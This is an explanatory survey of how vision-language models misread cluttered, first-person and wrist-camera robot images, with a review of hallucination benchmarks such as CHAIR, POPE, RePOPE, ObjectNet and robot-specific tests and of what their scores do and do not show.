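# How accurately vision-language models read first-person, wrist-camera and cluttered robot images

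## What a robot asks of a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a photograph of a kitchen and the question "what is on the counter?", it returns a sentence or a list. Roboticists like these models because they can name thousands of kinds of objects in a room nobody has prepared for them, whereas older object detectors covered only a fixed list of categories.

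A robot's software typically uses the VLM to produce a *scene reading*, a description of the objects in view and their states, such as a mug in the sink or a drawer standing open. Often a person then tells the robot what to do, but in some systems another model, the *task proposer*, suggests the next task based on the scene reading or the image itself. A bad reading can do more harm in these systems because no human who can see the room has chosen the task.

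VLMs are trained largely on photographs that people posted online. People photographing a mug tend to put it in the middle of the frame, in focus and upright. A robot's camera points wherever the robot is facing, so the mug may be small, blurred, tilted or half hidden behind a kettle. Researchers use the term *distribution shift* for such a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it processes in use.

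VLMs may read robot images much worse than web photographs, but the published comparisons don't clearly show this. Many robot benchmarks also use harder questions ("which mug could the arm reach first?" instead of "is there a mug?"), so a low score can come from the image or the question.

### How an image becomes text

Language models work on tokens, short pieces of text that the model handles as lists of numbers. A VLM converts images into the same format. It first divides the picture into a grid of small squares. A neural network called the image encoder turns each square into a list of numbers that also includes information from the rest of the picture. A small connecting network then converts these lists into *image tokens*, one per square, in the form that the language model accepts. The language model processes the image tokens along with the text of the question and produces its answer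 one text token at a time.

Designs differ in the size of the square, but 28 by 28 pixels per token is realistic. At that size, a picture of 1,080 by 810 pixels becomes about 1,100 tokens, and a mug 60 pixels across covers the area of four or five tokens. If the picture is shrunk to 320 by 240 pixels, the mug is 18 pixels across and covers less than half the area of one token. The encoder then represents the mug, the counter behind it and perhaps the edge of a kettle with a single list of numbers.

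Each word of the model's answer depends on both the image tokens and the words before it. Because the language model learned from many written descriptions of kitchens, "mug" is a likely continuation of "a kettle, a toaster and a" whether or not the picture contains one.

### Where the camera sits

An *egocentric image* comes from a camera that the acting person or robot carries. A robot's camera is usually on its head or body, which gives roughly the view of someone standing in the room. The image shows whole counters and tables, and most objects are some distance away and small in the frame. The image blurs when the robot drives or turns, and objects at the front of a shelf hide those behind them.

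A *wrist camera* sits on the robot arm near the gripper and moves with the hand, which brings it much closer to objects. Grannen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels*, used one to photograph library shelves, with the arm stopping at preset heights. Those conditions are about as controlled as they get for a wrist camera. During ordinary grasping, the camera views the target from above or from the side, the gripper takes up part of the frame, and the target may fill the rest, leaving few clues to what it is or where it is.

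An *external camera* stays fixed in the room and shows the robot and its workspace from outside. The view is steady, but objects can look small and the robot's own arm can block them. The camera can also show areas the robot cannot see. *ActOR* (2026) describes a humanoid that uses a room camera to help it clear away bottles in a mock operating room. Each single-bottle trial began with the bottle outside the robot's own view, and in every successful trial the system located it from the room camera. Some systems combine camera positions. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses left, right and wrist views of the same table.

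### Hallucinated, missed and misidentified objects

Suppose a robot's head camera shows a kitchen counter with a kettle, a yellow sponge, a bottle of green dish soap and a glass mug half hidden by the kettle. The vision-language model lists a kettle, a sponge, a bottle of lime juice and a banana.

- The banana is a *hallucinated object*, one that the model reports but that is not in the image. The task proposer may suggest putting the banana in the fruit bowl. At best the robot wastes an attempt, and at worst it picks up the nearest yellow thing.
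- The mug is a *missed object*, visible in the image but absent from the report. No proposed task will involve it, which sounds harmless until the proposer suggests sliding the kettle to the back of the counter.
- The dish soap is a *misidentified object*, visible but reported as something else. "Pour the juice into a glass" is a sensible task that the robot may well be able to carry out. This is arguably the worst of these errors, since nothing along the way need fail.

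A scorer who only compares the list of reported objects with the list of actual objects would count the soap as two errors, one missed object and one hallucinated object. Error counts therefore depend partly on the scoring method.

Mistakes like these occur in real trials. *ExploreVLM* (2025) compared three robot planners that all used OpenAI's GPT-4o as their VLM. The two older planners made errors such as mistaking Sprite for Pepsi and missing a cup that was blocking a drawer.

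### AutoRT, a robot fleet that chose its own tasks

The best-known system to put a task proposer behind a VLM is AutoRT, from Google DeepMind. It dates from January 2024, so its models are history, but the survey *Physical AI* (2026) still uses it to explain automated task selection. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, also describe it closely enough that one can follow an error through it. The purpose was to collect varied training data for robots, and each episode ran as follows:

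1. The robot drives to a spot near some objects and takes a picture with the camera on its head.
2. A VLM describes the scene in text and names five objects in it, for example soap, napkin, snack, cloth and sponge.
3. A language model receives that text, along with a list of rules that Ahn and colleagues call a robot constitution (no living things, nothing sharp, nothing heavier than a book), and proposes up to ten tasks.
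4. A further prompt to a language model filters the proposals. For each one, the output is either a way of carrying it out or a reason to reject it.
5. The software picks one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempts it. A simple scripted picking routine does the work, or a person by remote control, or RT-2, a learned robot policy (a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements).

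The proposer and the filter use only text. One worked example in the filter's prompt rejects "pick up a shadow" because a shadow is not a real object, which a language model can judge without an image. But the filter cannot reject "pick up the sponge" when there is no sponge on the table.

The scripted picking routine searches again for the named object and ends the episode if it finds nothing. So a hallucinated sponge usually wastes one attempt, unless the search mistakes something else for the sponge. The routine doesn't catch missed objects, because no later step searches for things that the VLM left out.

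AutoRT used 53 robots to collect 77,000 episodes over seven months in four office buildings. One person could supervise three to five of the mobile robots at a time. The scripted routine succeeded in 21% of its 73,293 episodes, human operators in 82% of 3,060 episodes, and RT-2 in 4.7% of 936 episodes. Some of the failed picks presumably began with a misread scene, but Ahn and colleagues do not break the failures down by cause, so the share is unknown.

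### What the task audit measured

Ahn and colleagues did check the proposals. They took 64 scenes, went through all 259 tasks that the system generated for them, and labelled each task for whether it was safe and feasible. The results:

| | Acceptable tasks | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before filtering | 228 of 259 | 88% |
| After filtering | 200 of 214 | 93% |

The filter rejected 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks (55%). The other 14 all came from the prompt for human-operated episodes, which encouraged unusual tasks, and the operators turned them down. The filter also rejected 28 acceptable tasks, which Ahn and colleagues thought worthwhile because they would rather it reject too many tasks than too few.

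These figures don't really give a perception error rate. If the labellers compared every task with the image, they should have counted any task about an absent object as infeasible, so at most 31 of the 259 tasks (12%) could have had that fault. But Ahn and colleagues do not say how the labellers decided. A list of tasks also doesn't show which objects the model missed, and a task based on a misidentified object can look feasible. The 31 also include tasks that were infeasible for reasons unrelated to vision, such as needing two arms.

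A smaller test in the same paper suggests that feasibility depends heavily on the language model that proposes the tasks. Pairing a random verb with an object the VLM had named produced 39 feasible tasks out of 75, while the language model without extra guidance produced 62 out of 75. Both methods started from the VLM's reading of the scene, and the gap comes from proposals like "open keyboard", which are infeasible however accurate that reading is.

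Ahn and colleagues also compared two VLMs, PaLI and FlexCap, as scene describers on 70 scenes. They scored each by how varied the resulting task descriptions were, and FlexCap scored slightly higher. This measure suited their goal of collecting diverse data, but it could mislead as a guide to accuracy, because a VLM that invents objects might well produce more varied tasks.

In their limitations, they list hallucinated objects, poor generalisation to new environments and motion blur as failures that can spread through the system, but they give no rate for any of them. Someone deciding how far to trust a robot's scene readings would want those rates first.

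### Whether later systems supply the missing number

Some later systems require the VLM to work out less from the image. In *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2024) had people write the list of tasks for each table, because the VLM on its own might suggest opening a microwave that the arm could not reach. The VLM only judged which of the listed tasks were currently possible. In one set of prompts in *GUILD* (2026), the VLM that proposes training tasks receives written lists of the objects and places available in each scene.

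Other systems rely on the VLM more than AutoRT did. *RADAR* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has a VLM list every candidate object with its shape, then treats the list as a "hard constraint" on what the robot may plan to touch. This step is meant to reduce hallucinations in planning, and it probably helps, but the robot may still plan to touch a hallucinated object on the list and can't plan to touch an object the VLM missed. *Imagine, Verify, Execute* (2025) is structured much like AutoRT, with a scene describer that feeds a module that generates new arrangements of the objects, and a verifier that removes implausible plans.

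PlayWorld has the VLM propose tasks directly from the camera images instead of from a written description, for up to eight hours without supervision. Wrong names may not matter much here, because Yin and colleagues want varied collisions, slips and drops to train a video model on. They even reword instructions deliberately (a "block" may become an "object") to make the robot behave less predictably. A missed object is clearly a problem only in the VLM's other job, spotting objects that have drifted towards the edge of the robot's reach.

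The main results of these projects measure how well the whole system performs. Wang and colleagues report success rates of up to 90% on long simulated tasks, and Yin and colleagues report better video prediction. Readers can't work out from these figures how often the VLM named the objects correctly. Some system may have published that rate, since new ones appear every few months and Yin and colleagues cite one closely related to their own, called Tether. The closest figures measure a related quantity.

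One question concerns object states, such as whether the green block is in the brown bowl. Zhou and colleagues used a VLM to classify whether a robot had completed its task, based on the final frame from a fixed overhead camera. Its classifications matched their hand labels in 78.87% of 546 episodes. The VLM correctly classified every real success, but only 63% of the episodes it passed were successes, which implies that it passed about a third of failed attempts. The VLM's answers to the same kind of question also determined which tasks to propose, so the proposals presumably suffered from similar errors, though Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often.

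Grannen and colleagues tested models for the library robot on 71 hand-labelled shelf images. The open model Qwen2.5 scored 32.4% at identifying books, and Google's Gemini scored 43.7%. After further training on the robot's own pictures, Qwen2.5 reached 71.8%. The starting scores are low, but the models had to read worn and partly hidden spines, mostly in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which is much harder than noticing a mug. The robot also followed a fixed scanning routine and had no task proposer.

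Two physical tests of robots with assigned tasks found very different rates of failure from visual errors. In *ActOR*, 6 of 20 bottle-disposal trials failed, and in 5 of those the VLM had missed or misidentified the bottle. That is 25% of all trials, but with only 20 trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), 13 of 60 episodes with a mobile robot failed, only 2 of them through visual misunderstanding. Both tests count only misreadings that ended a trial, so they would miss other errors, such as hallucinating an object the robot was not asked to fetch.

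## What scores on web photographs do and do not tell you

Robot papers rarely report how often a VLM hallucinates or misses objects, but researchers have published such rates for web photographs since 2018. Most of them use the same collection, COCO (Common Objects in Context). Its annotators marked the objects in each photograph that belong to any of 80 categories, such as person, chair, cup and banana. A program can grade a model against these marks without anyone looking at the pictures again. People comparing VLMs will mostly see two scores based on the marks, CHAIR and POPE.

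### CHAIR: grading a description

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). The model writes a description of a photograph. A program then picks out every word that refers to one of the 80 categories, with the help of a synonym list ("player" counts as a person), and checks each object against COCO's marks and against captions that people wrote for the same picture. The result is two fractions, and lower is better for both:

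- CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned
- CHAIR_s = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

One captioning system of the time described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but there was no bench in the image. The caption mentions three objects (a person, a phone and a bench), so its CHAIR_i, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, is 33%. In tests by Rohrbach and colleagues, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object, depending on the system.

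We can apply the same procedure to the kitchen counter from earlier, where the VLM listed a kettle, a sponge, a bottle of lime juice and a banana. COCO has no category for kettles or sponges, so the program skips both. It has a "bottle" category, and there is a bottle of dish soap on the counter, so the lime juice counts as correct. The banana counts as hallucinated, which makes CHAIR_i one in two. The missed mug has no effect because CHAIR only counts objects that the caption mentions. Rohrbach and colleagues reasoned that a caption is a summary and nobody expects it to list everything. That is fair for captions, but a robot's scene reading is closer to an inventory.

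CHAIR also depends heavily on how much the model writes. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave five models two prompts that mean nearly the same thing, one for "a short caption" and one for "a brief description". With the second prompt, the average caption from LLaVA, an early open VLM, was 91 words instead of 64, and the share of its captions with a hallucinated object was 62.7% instead of 32.7%. InstructBLIP scored under 4% with either prompt, far better than the rest, but it wrote only about eight words per picture. When Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *SAKED*, asked InstructBLIP for a detailed description, 48.4% of its captions contained a hallucinated object.

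CHAIR evaluations now usually use long descriptions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, uses a prompt for a detailed description and allows up to 512 tokens. A CHAIR score is very hard to interpret without the prompt and caption length.

### POPE: yes-or-no questions

Li, Du and colleagues wanted a score that didn't depend on caption length, so they designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). The tester asks "Is there a chair in the image?" and the model answers yes or no. The COCO version uses 500 photographs with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. It comes in three variants, which differ only in how the tester chooses the absent objects:

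- *Random*: any categories that are not in the picture.
- *Popular*: the categories that are most common in the whole collection but missing from this picture.
- *Adversarial*: the missing categories that most often appear alongside the objects in this picture. A dining table with a fork on it might lead to a question about a knife.

The harder variants exist because models tend to hallucinate likely objects. In the captions that Li, Du and colleagues collected, roughly half of the hallucinated objects belonged to COCO's ten most common categories. For pictures of dining tables, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects belonged to the ten categories that most often appear with a dining table. Rohrbach and colleagues had found the same tendency in 2018, when a system's caption for a plate of broccoli mentioned a fork that wasn't there. They also found that most systems hallucinated more when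 the test captions combined objects in ways absent from the training captions. For one of the better systems, the share of captions with hallucinated objects rose from 8.4% to 11.3%.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Suppose a tester asks a model 20 questions of this kind about a kitchen photograph, ten about objects that are there and ten about objects that aren't. The numbers are invented:

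| | Model answers yes | Model answers no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object present (10) | 8 | 2 |
| Object absent (10) | 1 | 9 |

- *Accuracy* is the share of all answers that are right: 17 of 20, or 85%.
- *Precision* is the share of yes answers that are right: 8 of 9, or 89%. The ninth is a hallucinated object.
- *Recall* is the share of present objects that get a yes: 8 of 10, or 80%. The other two are missed objects.
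- *F1* combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR ÷ (P + R), which gives 84% here. It stays low if either of them is low.

POPE's main score is F1, and a model that answers yes to every question gets 66.7%, from 50% precision and 100% recall. In 2023 LLaVA answered yes to 99% of the adversarial questions and scored 67.0%. Li, Du and colleagues reported that POPE is stable under rewording, since LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% across four phrasings of the question. This is weak evidence of stability, because a model that nearly always answers yes will score in that range whatever the wording.

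For a robot, precision and recall are more useful separately than combined, and both depend on the prompt. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) compares two ways of prompting models to name the objects in a picture. GPT-4o had 97.5% precision and 75.8% recall with the first, and 89.1% precision and 88.4% recall with the second. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had lower precision and higher recall with the second, so the prompt partly determines whether a robot gets hallucinated objects or missed ones.

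### Most objects are absent from most rooms

Half of POPE's questions have the answer yes, but most object categories are absent from a real room. Suppose a robot asks about all 80 COCO categories in the invented kitchen, where ten are present and 70 are absent, and the model makes errors at the same rates as before. It finds 8 of the 10 objects present and wrongly answers yes for 7 of the 70 absent ones. Precision drops from 89% to 53%. Accuracy rises to 89%, because 70 of the 80 questions now have the answer no and the model gets 63 of those right.

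Good models do much better than this one. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) ran POPE on 17 open models, and the largest, InternVL2.5-78B, wrongly answered yes to only 12 of the 1,500 random questions about absent objects (0.8%). At that rate, checking each picture for 70 absent categories would still produce about one hallucinated object for every two pictures. On the adversarial questions, the model wrongly answered yes to 112 of 1,500 (7.5%). Hallucinated objects in a kitchen would therefore tend to be things that belong in a kitchen, and would not stand out as errors to a task proposer.

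A robot's prompt also tends to be an open question ("what is on the counter?") rather than a series of yes-or-no questions about listed objects. Li, Du and colleagues checked whether the two kinds of answer agree. When asked about each of the 1,034 objects mentioned in its captions, MiniGPT-4 answered yes for 961. InstructBLIP answered yes for all 664 of its own. Yes-or-no scores therefore seem to carry over reasonably well to descriptions, at least for these two models.

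### Eighty familiar categories

COCO has categories for giraffes and snowboards but none for kettles, sponges or screwdrivers. People often photograph nearly everything on its list, so VLMs' training data contains many examples. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) gives a rough idea of how accurate VLMs are on objects that are rarer online. GPT-4 and Gemini recognised 79% to 82% of products that are common on the web, but only 30% to 32% of specialised equipment with fewer than 500 pictures online. The equipment test had just 100 images, so its figures could be off by several points, but the gap is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

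The categories are coarse as well. "Bottle" covers dish soap and lime juice alike, so neither CHAIR nor POPE would register the misidentified soap.

### Errors in the answer key

Neuhaus and Hein had two people recheck all 500 POPE photographs. Of the questions labelled yes, 9.3% were labelled wrongly and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Of those labelled no, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. The wrong yes labels were mostly lookalikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. The wrong no labels came from things the annotators had overlooked, such as people behind glass, chairs hidden by a tennis player and a strip of carrot in coleslaw. Objects in robot images are often small and half hidden too, so anyone labelling such images by hand should expect to overlook some.

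RePOPE, the corrected version, fixes the wrong labels and drops the ambiguous questions. That leaves about 2,700 of the 3,000 questions in each variant. Average F1 scores rose for most models, and the ranking changed a lot:

| Model | F1 on POPE (rank of 17) | F1 on RePOPE (rank of 17) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) |

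InternVL2.5-26B answers yes more readily than the other two models, and the original POPE answer key marked it correct when it mistook scooters for motorcycles. Correcting the key almost doubled the number of false yes answers for most models on the random variant. Differences of a point or two on the original POPE mean very little.

 

*SpecLook* (2026) shows that many of a good system's apparent errors can come from faults in the answer key. The system accepts some answers after a single look at the picture, and 234 of those were wrong by the original POPE labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of the 234 were right, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong. With those corrections, 98.0% of all the answers accepted after one look were correct. These questions are presumably easier than average, since the system passes doubtful ones on for further checking.

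### What recent models score

Li, Kong and colleagues ran both tests on older and newer open models, with detailed descriptions for CHAIR and the average of the three variants for POPE:

| Model | CHAIR_i | CHAIR_s | POPE F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | 14.1% | 49.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (2025) | 9.8% | 40.0% | 81.4% |
| InternVL3 (2025) | 7.8% | 31.6% | 90.7% |

So, according to COCO's labels, even the best of these models mentioned at least one absent object in almost a third of its detailed descriptions. The results also depend on the photographs. On AMBER, another hallucination test with its own pictures, only 3.7% of the objects that Qwen2.5-VL mentioned were hallucinated.

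Qwen2.5-VL hallucinated less than LLaVA-1.5 in its descriptions but scored slightly lower on POPE. Li, Kong and colleagues raised its F1 to 87.2% without further training, by changing only how the model's output tokens are picked. The lower score therefore probably reflects how the model tends to answer as much as what it can see in the image.

Papers from 2026 still mostly test open models that are a year or more old. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) uses the RePOPE labels for COCO but tests two models from 2023. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses POPE and CHAIR with LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-2.5. The strongest models available to a robot today presumably do better, but POPE scores can't rise much further, because many of the models that Neuhaus and Hein tested were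 already right more than 90% of the time on both present and absent objects. Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding DASH-B, a test with harder absent objects.

### ObjectNet: the same objects, photographed differently

All these scores come from pictures that somebody wanted to share, so a model can do well by relying on the usual poses and backgrounds. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) is a test built to remove this photographer bias.

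Paid crowd workers photographed objects in their own homes. The software assigned each worker a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), a viewpoint (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. The worker turned the object to match an animated box on the phone screen. Of 95,824 pictures from 5,982 workers, 50,000 passed the checks. They cover 313 kinds of household object, including kettles, sponges, dish soap and mugs, so the list is much closer to a home robot's surroundings than COCO's.

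Barbu and colleagues tested six image classifiers from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs. On the 113 categories that the two datasets share, accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The top answer from ResNet-152, a widely used classifier, was correct for 29% of ObjectNet pictures. In a preliminary test, seven people scored about 95%.

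To see what caused the drop, the ObjectNet paper compared the best and worst conditions for each object. Accuracy varied by about 15 points with the room, 20 with the rotation and 15 with the viewpoint. These figures probably overstate the effects somewhat, because sorting conditions from best to worst produces a spread even when the differences are random, and some rotations had only a few pictures per object. Further training helped less than usual. Training on eight ObjectNet pictures per category raised ResNet-152's accuracy from 29% to 39%, and training on 64 raised it to only 50%.

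Newer image encoders have closed much of this gap. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, pairs an image encoder with a text encoder and learned from web pictures and their captions. It classifies a picture by picking the candidate label whose text matches the picture most closely. The largest original version got about 72% on ObjectNet and 76% on ImageNet without training on the labels of either, though the two figures cover different sets of categories. The strongest encoders of 2025 reach roughly 80% on ObjectNet. Many VLMs use CLIP or one of its successors as their image encoder, so unusual angles should reduce their accuracy much less than they did for the classifiers of 2018. This is an inference, because describing a scene is harder than picking a label from a list.

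ObjectNet is deliberately easy in other ways. The object sits near the centre of the picture, other things rarely cover it, and workers had to confirm that the picture was not too blurry.

### Photographs by blind and low-vision people

People who cannot see the screen well take pictures with many of the faults that ObjectNet excludes. Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) used two collections of such pictures in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*. ORBIT has 3,822 phone videos of 486 objects by 67 people, who filmed each object alone and among other objects. VizWiz-Classification has 8,900 pictures people took through an app to get help with visual questions.

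Across 25 versions of CLIP, average accuracy was 15 points lower on these pictures than on two web collections, COCO and Open Images. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for the best version to 22.8 for the worst. But the collections also contain different objects, so the 15-point gap combines the effects of picture quality and subject matter.

Massiceti and colleagues separated the two with logistic regression, a statistical method that here estimates how much each fault changes the chance of a correct answer when the other recorded factors stay the same. The average changes, in percentage points:

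| Fault | ORBIT | VizWiz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blur | −11 | −1 |
| Rotated view | −9 | −8 |
| Object partly hidden | −9 | −14 |
| Too dark or too bright | −23 | −8 |

The effects add up when a picture has several faults. The two columns differ a lot on blur and lighting, so I would treat any single figure here as rough.

 

Bad framing even appeared to help in ORBIT, probably because contributors began each video close to the object and then moved back, so the badly framed pictures were also the close-ups. Distance was not among the recorded factors, and similar overlaps may have affected the other estimates.

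Unfamiliar objects lowered accuracy more than most picture faults did. When CLIP chose among 20 labels for an object filmed alone, it got 58.9% right for ordinary objects such as keys and 41.8% for objects that assist blind people, such as Braille displays. When the objects were filmed among other items, accuracy fell to 50.9% and 25.8%. The assistive objects appear 16 to 17 times less often than the ordinary ones in the captions of three large training collections, and the accuracy gap stayed about the same for versions of CLIP with more training data. Picture faults generally reduced accuracy no more for assistive objects than for ordinary ones.

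Five example pictures of each candidate object raised accuracy on assistive objects filmed alone from 41.8% to 86.2%, almost level with ordinary objects. In clutter, accuracy on assistive objects reached only 54.5%, against 69.1% for ordinary objects, and even 40 examples did not close that gap.

### How far this carries over to a robot

ObjectNet and ORBIT help show whether robot images are hard in themselves, because the task is always to name the object. Harder questions therefore cannot explain the drop on ObjectNet, or the eight points that CLIP lost on ordinary ORBIT objects when other things surrounded them. This is decent evidence that the way an object is photographed lowers accuracy by itself, although the models with the largest drops are ones that nobody would now put on a robot.

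Models' rankings on web photographs probably carry over to robot images better than their scores do. Classifiers that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, though all of them lost 40 points or more. A VLM that does poorly on RePOPE is therefore a bad candidate for a robot, but a score of 94% there doesn't mean that 94% of its readings on a robot will be right.

Even the phone pictures are easier than a robot's, because someone pointed the camera at a particular object and, in ORBIT, started close to it. A robot driving past a counter isn't aiming its camera at any one object. Each picture in ObjectNet and ORBIT also has only one target object, and the model picks its name from a list. A robot needs to identify everything on the counter, and a test with one target per picture doesn't measure how many other objects a VLM would miss or hallucinate.

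## Scores on first-person and robot images

Vision-language models score badly on most published tests that use pictures from robots or body-worn cameras. On several tests from 2025 and 2026, strong models answered only 40% to 60% of the questions correctly, whereas good models are right more than 90% of the time about whether a web photograph contains a chair. Few of the questions on the robot and body-camera tests ask which objects are in view, so this gap is not a good measure of the camera's effect. Scores for separate types of question give a better idea of how much of the gap comes from perception.

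### Trick questions about first-person video

Seth, Tyagi and colleagues (2025), in *EGOILLUSION*, set out to provoke hallucinations. They collected 1,400 videos from cameras that people wore while cooking, cleaning, painting or shopping, and annotators wrote 8,000 questions about them. The annotators used three kinds of trap:

- They swapped the object a person handled for another object in the scene. A video of someone cutting a banana might come with the question "Did the person cut the orange?"
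- They asked about something that is not in the video at all, as in "Why did the person leave their hat?"
- They changed the order of events.

Only the hat question tests for a hallucinated object in the strict sense. The orange may well be on the counter, so a model that wrongly answers yes to the orange question has misread the action.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024, got 58.8% and 59.4% right, and three people averaged 86.1%. A coin toss would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so these are poor scores. They vary a lot by type of question, though (leaving out questions about sounds):

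| Question about | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which objects appear | 88.4% | 73.9% | 68.1% |
| What the hands do with objects | 84.2% | 66.7% | 61.8% |
| Changes in an object's state | 91.1% | 58.4% | 56.5% |
| The order of events | 86.5% | 47.5% | 60.8% |
| Details of an episode, such as where something was left | 80.1% | 53.2% | 51.4% |

The overall gap between people and GPT-4o is 27 points. It falls to 14.5 points, about half, on questions about which objects appear, which are close to what reading a scene requires. For Gemini, the gap shrinks less, from 27 points to 20.

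Object states look like a bigger problem. Both models scored more than 30 points below people on changes of state, and a robot needs to know whether a drawer is open. These questions are harder than judging a drawer in a single picture because they require following an object through a video. For example, one asks whether the person put down the blender jar after taking it. Still, the result fits the robot trial in which a VLM judged about a third of failed attempts to be successes.

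Seth and colleagues also reviewed 1,000 wrong answers by hand. They attributed 48.6% of Gemini's errors to perception, and 43.7% of those made by MiniCPM, a small open model. Their perception category includes actions and sounds, so misread objects presumably account for a smaller share. GPT-4o's object score may also be slightly too high, because the researchers used GPT-4o to list the background objects in each video, and the people who corrected the list may have missed some of the same objects.

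Training on first-person video made no visible difference here. The five open models with such training scored between 47.6% and 58.7%, and the four without it scored between 55.8% and 58.9%. This is only weak evidence that the first-person viewpoint did not cause most of the errors, since the models differ in many other ways.

First-person footage may also be poor material for learning the names of things. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the words in a collection match the pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1. A set of captioned web photographs scored 0.92. Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video, scored 0.02 because people rarely talk about what is in front of them.

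### One model, many kinds of question

Dang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ECBench*, separate question types more finely. Their 4,324 questions concern 386 indoor videos, some of them from simulated robots searching a house. GPT-4o, with 32 frames from each video, had these scores:

| Question type | GPT-4o (2024) |
| --- | --- |
| Attributes of an object | 75.0% |
| Recognising an object | 72.2% |
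| Counting | 54.2% |
| Reading text | 49.0% |
| Spatial relations between objects | 47.9% |

The model scored 72% on recognising objects, well short of the 97% that people averaged on the wider group of questions that includes object recognition. It scored 24 points lower on spatial relations in the same collection of videos.

Some of the missing 28% is unrelated to how well the model reads a picture. GPT-4o's score for recognising objects fell to 65.6% when it received 8 frames per video instead of 32, presumably because some objects were not clearly visible in any of the 8.

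Dang and colleagues also asked questions with a faulty premise, such as ones about an object that isn't there or isn't clearly identified. GPT-4o got 7.7% of these right and people got 82.7%. GPT-4o recognises objects 72% of the time, so poor recognition can hardly explain an error rate above 90%, and most of the errors must come from answering as if the premise were true. A robot's software can avoid some of them by asking the model "is there a mug?" before "which shelf is the mug on?"

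The model did better, scoring 66%, on questions about objects in unlikely places, such as table-tennis paddles in a kitchen. A model that relied only on what a scene usually contains would tend to miss these objects.

A model can also get part of its score without visual input. When Dang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the questions without the video, it scored 24.1 out of 100. They cite a score of 33.5 for the same kind of blind trial on OpenEQA, a 2024 test with freely worded questions about indoor scenes, so an OpenEQA score of 50, for example, would depend less on vision than it seems to. Lin and colleagues list OpenEQA among the first-person and robot tests on which leading models fall well short of people. They also cite accuracies of 24% to 52% on WearVQA, a test for wearable cameras.

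### Questions built from robot recordings

In *Robo2VLM*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025) made 684,710 multiple-choice questions, each with five options, using images from real robots. They started from 176,000 recordings of people steering robot arms by remote control. The recordings typically include the gripper's position and how wide it was open, and some include the force on it, so software could work out the right answers without human labels.

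The questions come in 11 types, and none of them asks which objects are present. If an object matters, the question names it. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from 2025, scored 37.8% overall in a test on 2,000 of the questions, where guessing would get 20%. Its scores on six of the types:

| Question | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
| --- | --- |
| Can the robot reach the object? | 85.0% |
| What will the robot do next? | 71.1% |
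| Has the robot completed the task? | 51.9% |
| Which of these points is closer to the camera? | 28.2% |
| In which direction is the object from the gripper? | 22.3% |
| Which point in the right-hand picture matches this one in the left? | 15.7% |

Scores on pictures from the same set of recordings therefore ranged from 85% to below chance, depending on the question. Poor image quality can't explain this range. People also found the direction question hard, answering 60.0% correctly, compared with 96.7% for reachability. A single picture may not contain enough depth information to answer the direction question.

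The 85% also needs some caution because somebody in these recordings was usually about to pick the object up. A model that tends to answer "yes, reachable" may therefore score well without judging any distances.

One of the training experiments suggests that the original errors were not failures to see the object. Chen and colleagues trained an older model, LLaVA 1.6, on up to 50,000 of the questions and left its vision layers unchanged. Its accuracy on reachability rose from 29% to 80%. Since the image encoder's output was the same as before, either it already contained the information needed for the extra correct answers, or the model simply learned which answer is usually right.

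### RoboVista's 474 expert questions

Automatically generated questions can only cover what a robot's sensors record. For *RoboVista*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven robotics researchers write questions by hand, each based on a decision that a working robot system has to make. The 474 questions have five options each, and the images come from a robot's own cameras or show the robot at work. At least one other expert checked every question, and reviewers revised or dropped any that had several plausible answers or relied on something outside the image.

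The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, scored 56.5%. Guessing would get 20%, and a language model that never saw the pictures got 25.1%, so the wording of the options gives little away. The scores by setting:

| Setting | Text-only model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-235B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgery | 26.1% | 76.1% | 69.6% |
| Home | 30.8% | 63.2% | 53.9% |
| Open robot datasets | 24.0% | 58.3% | 56.9% |
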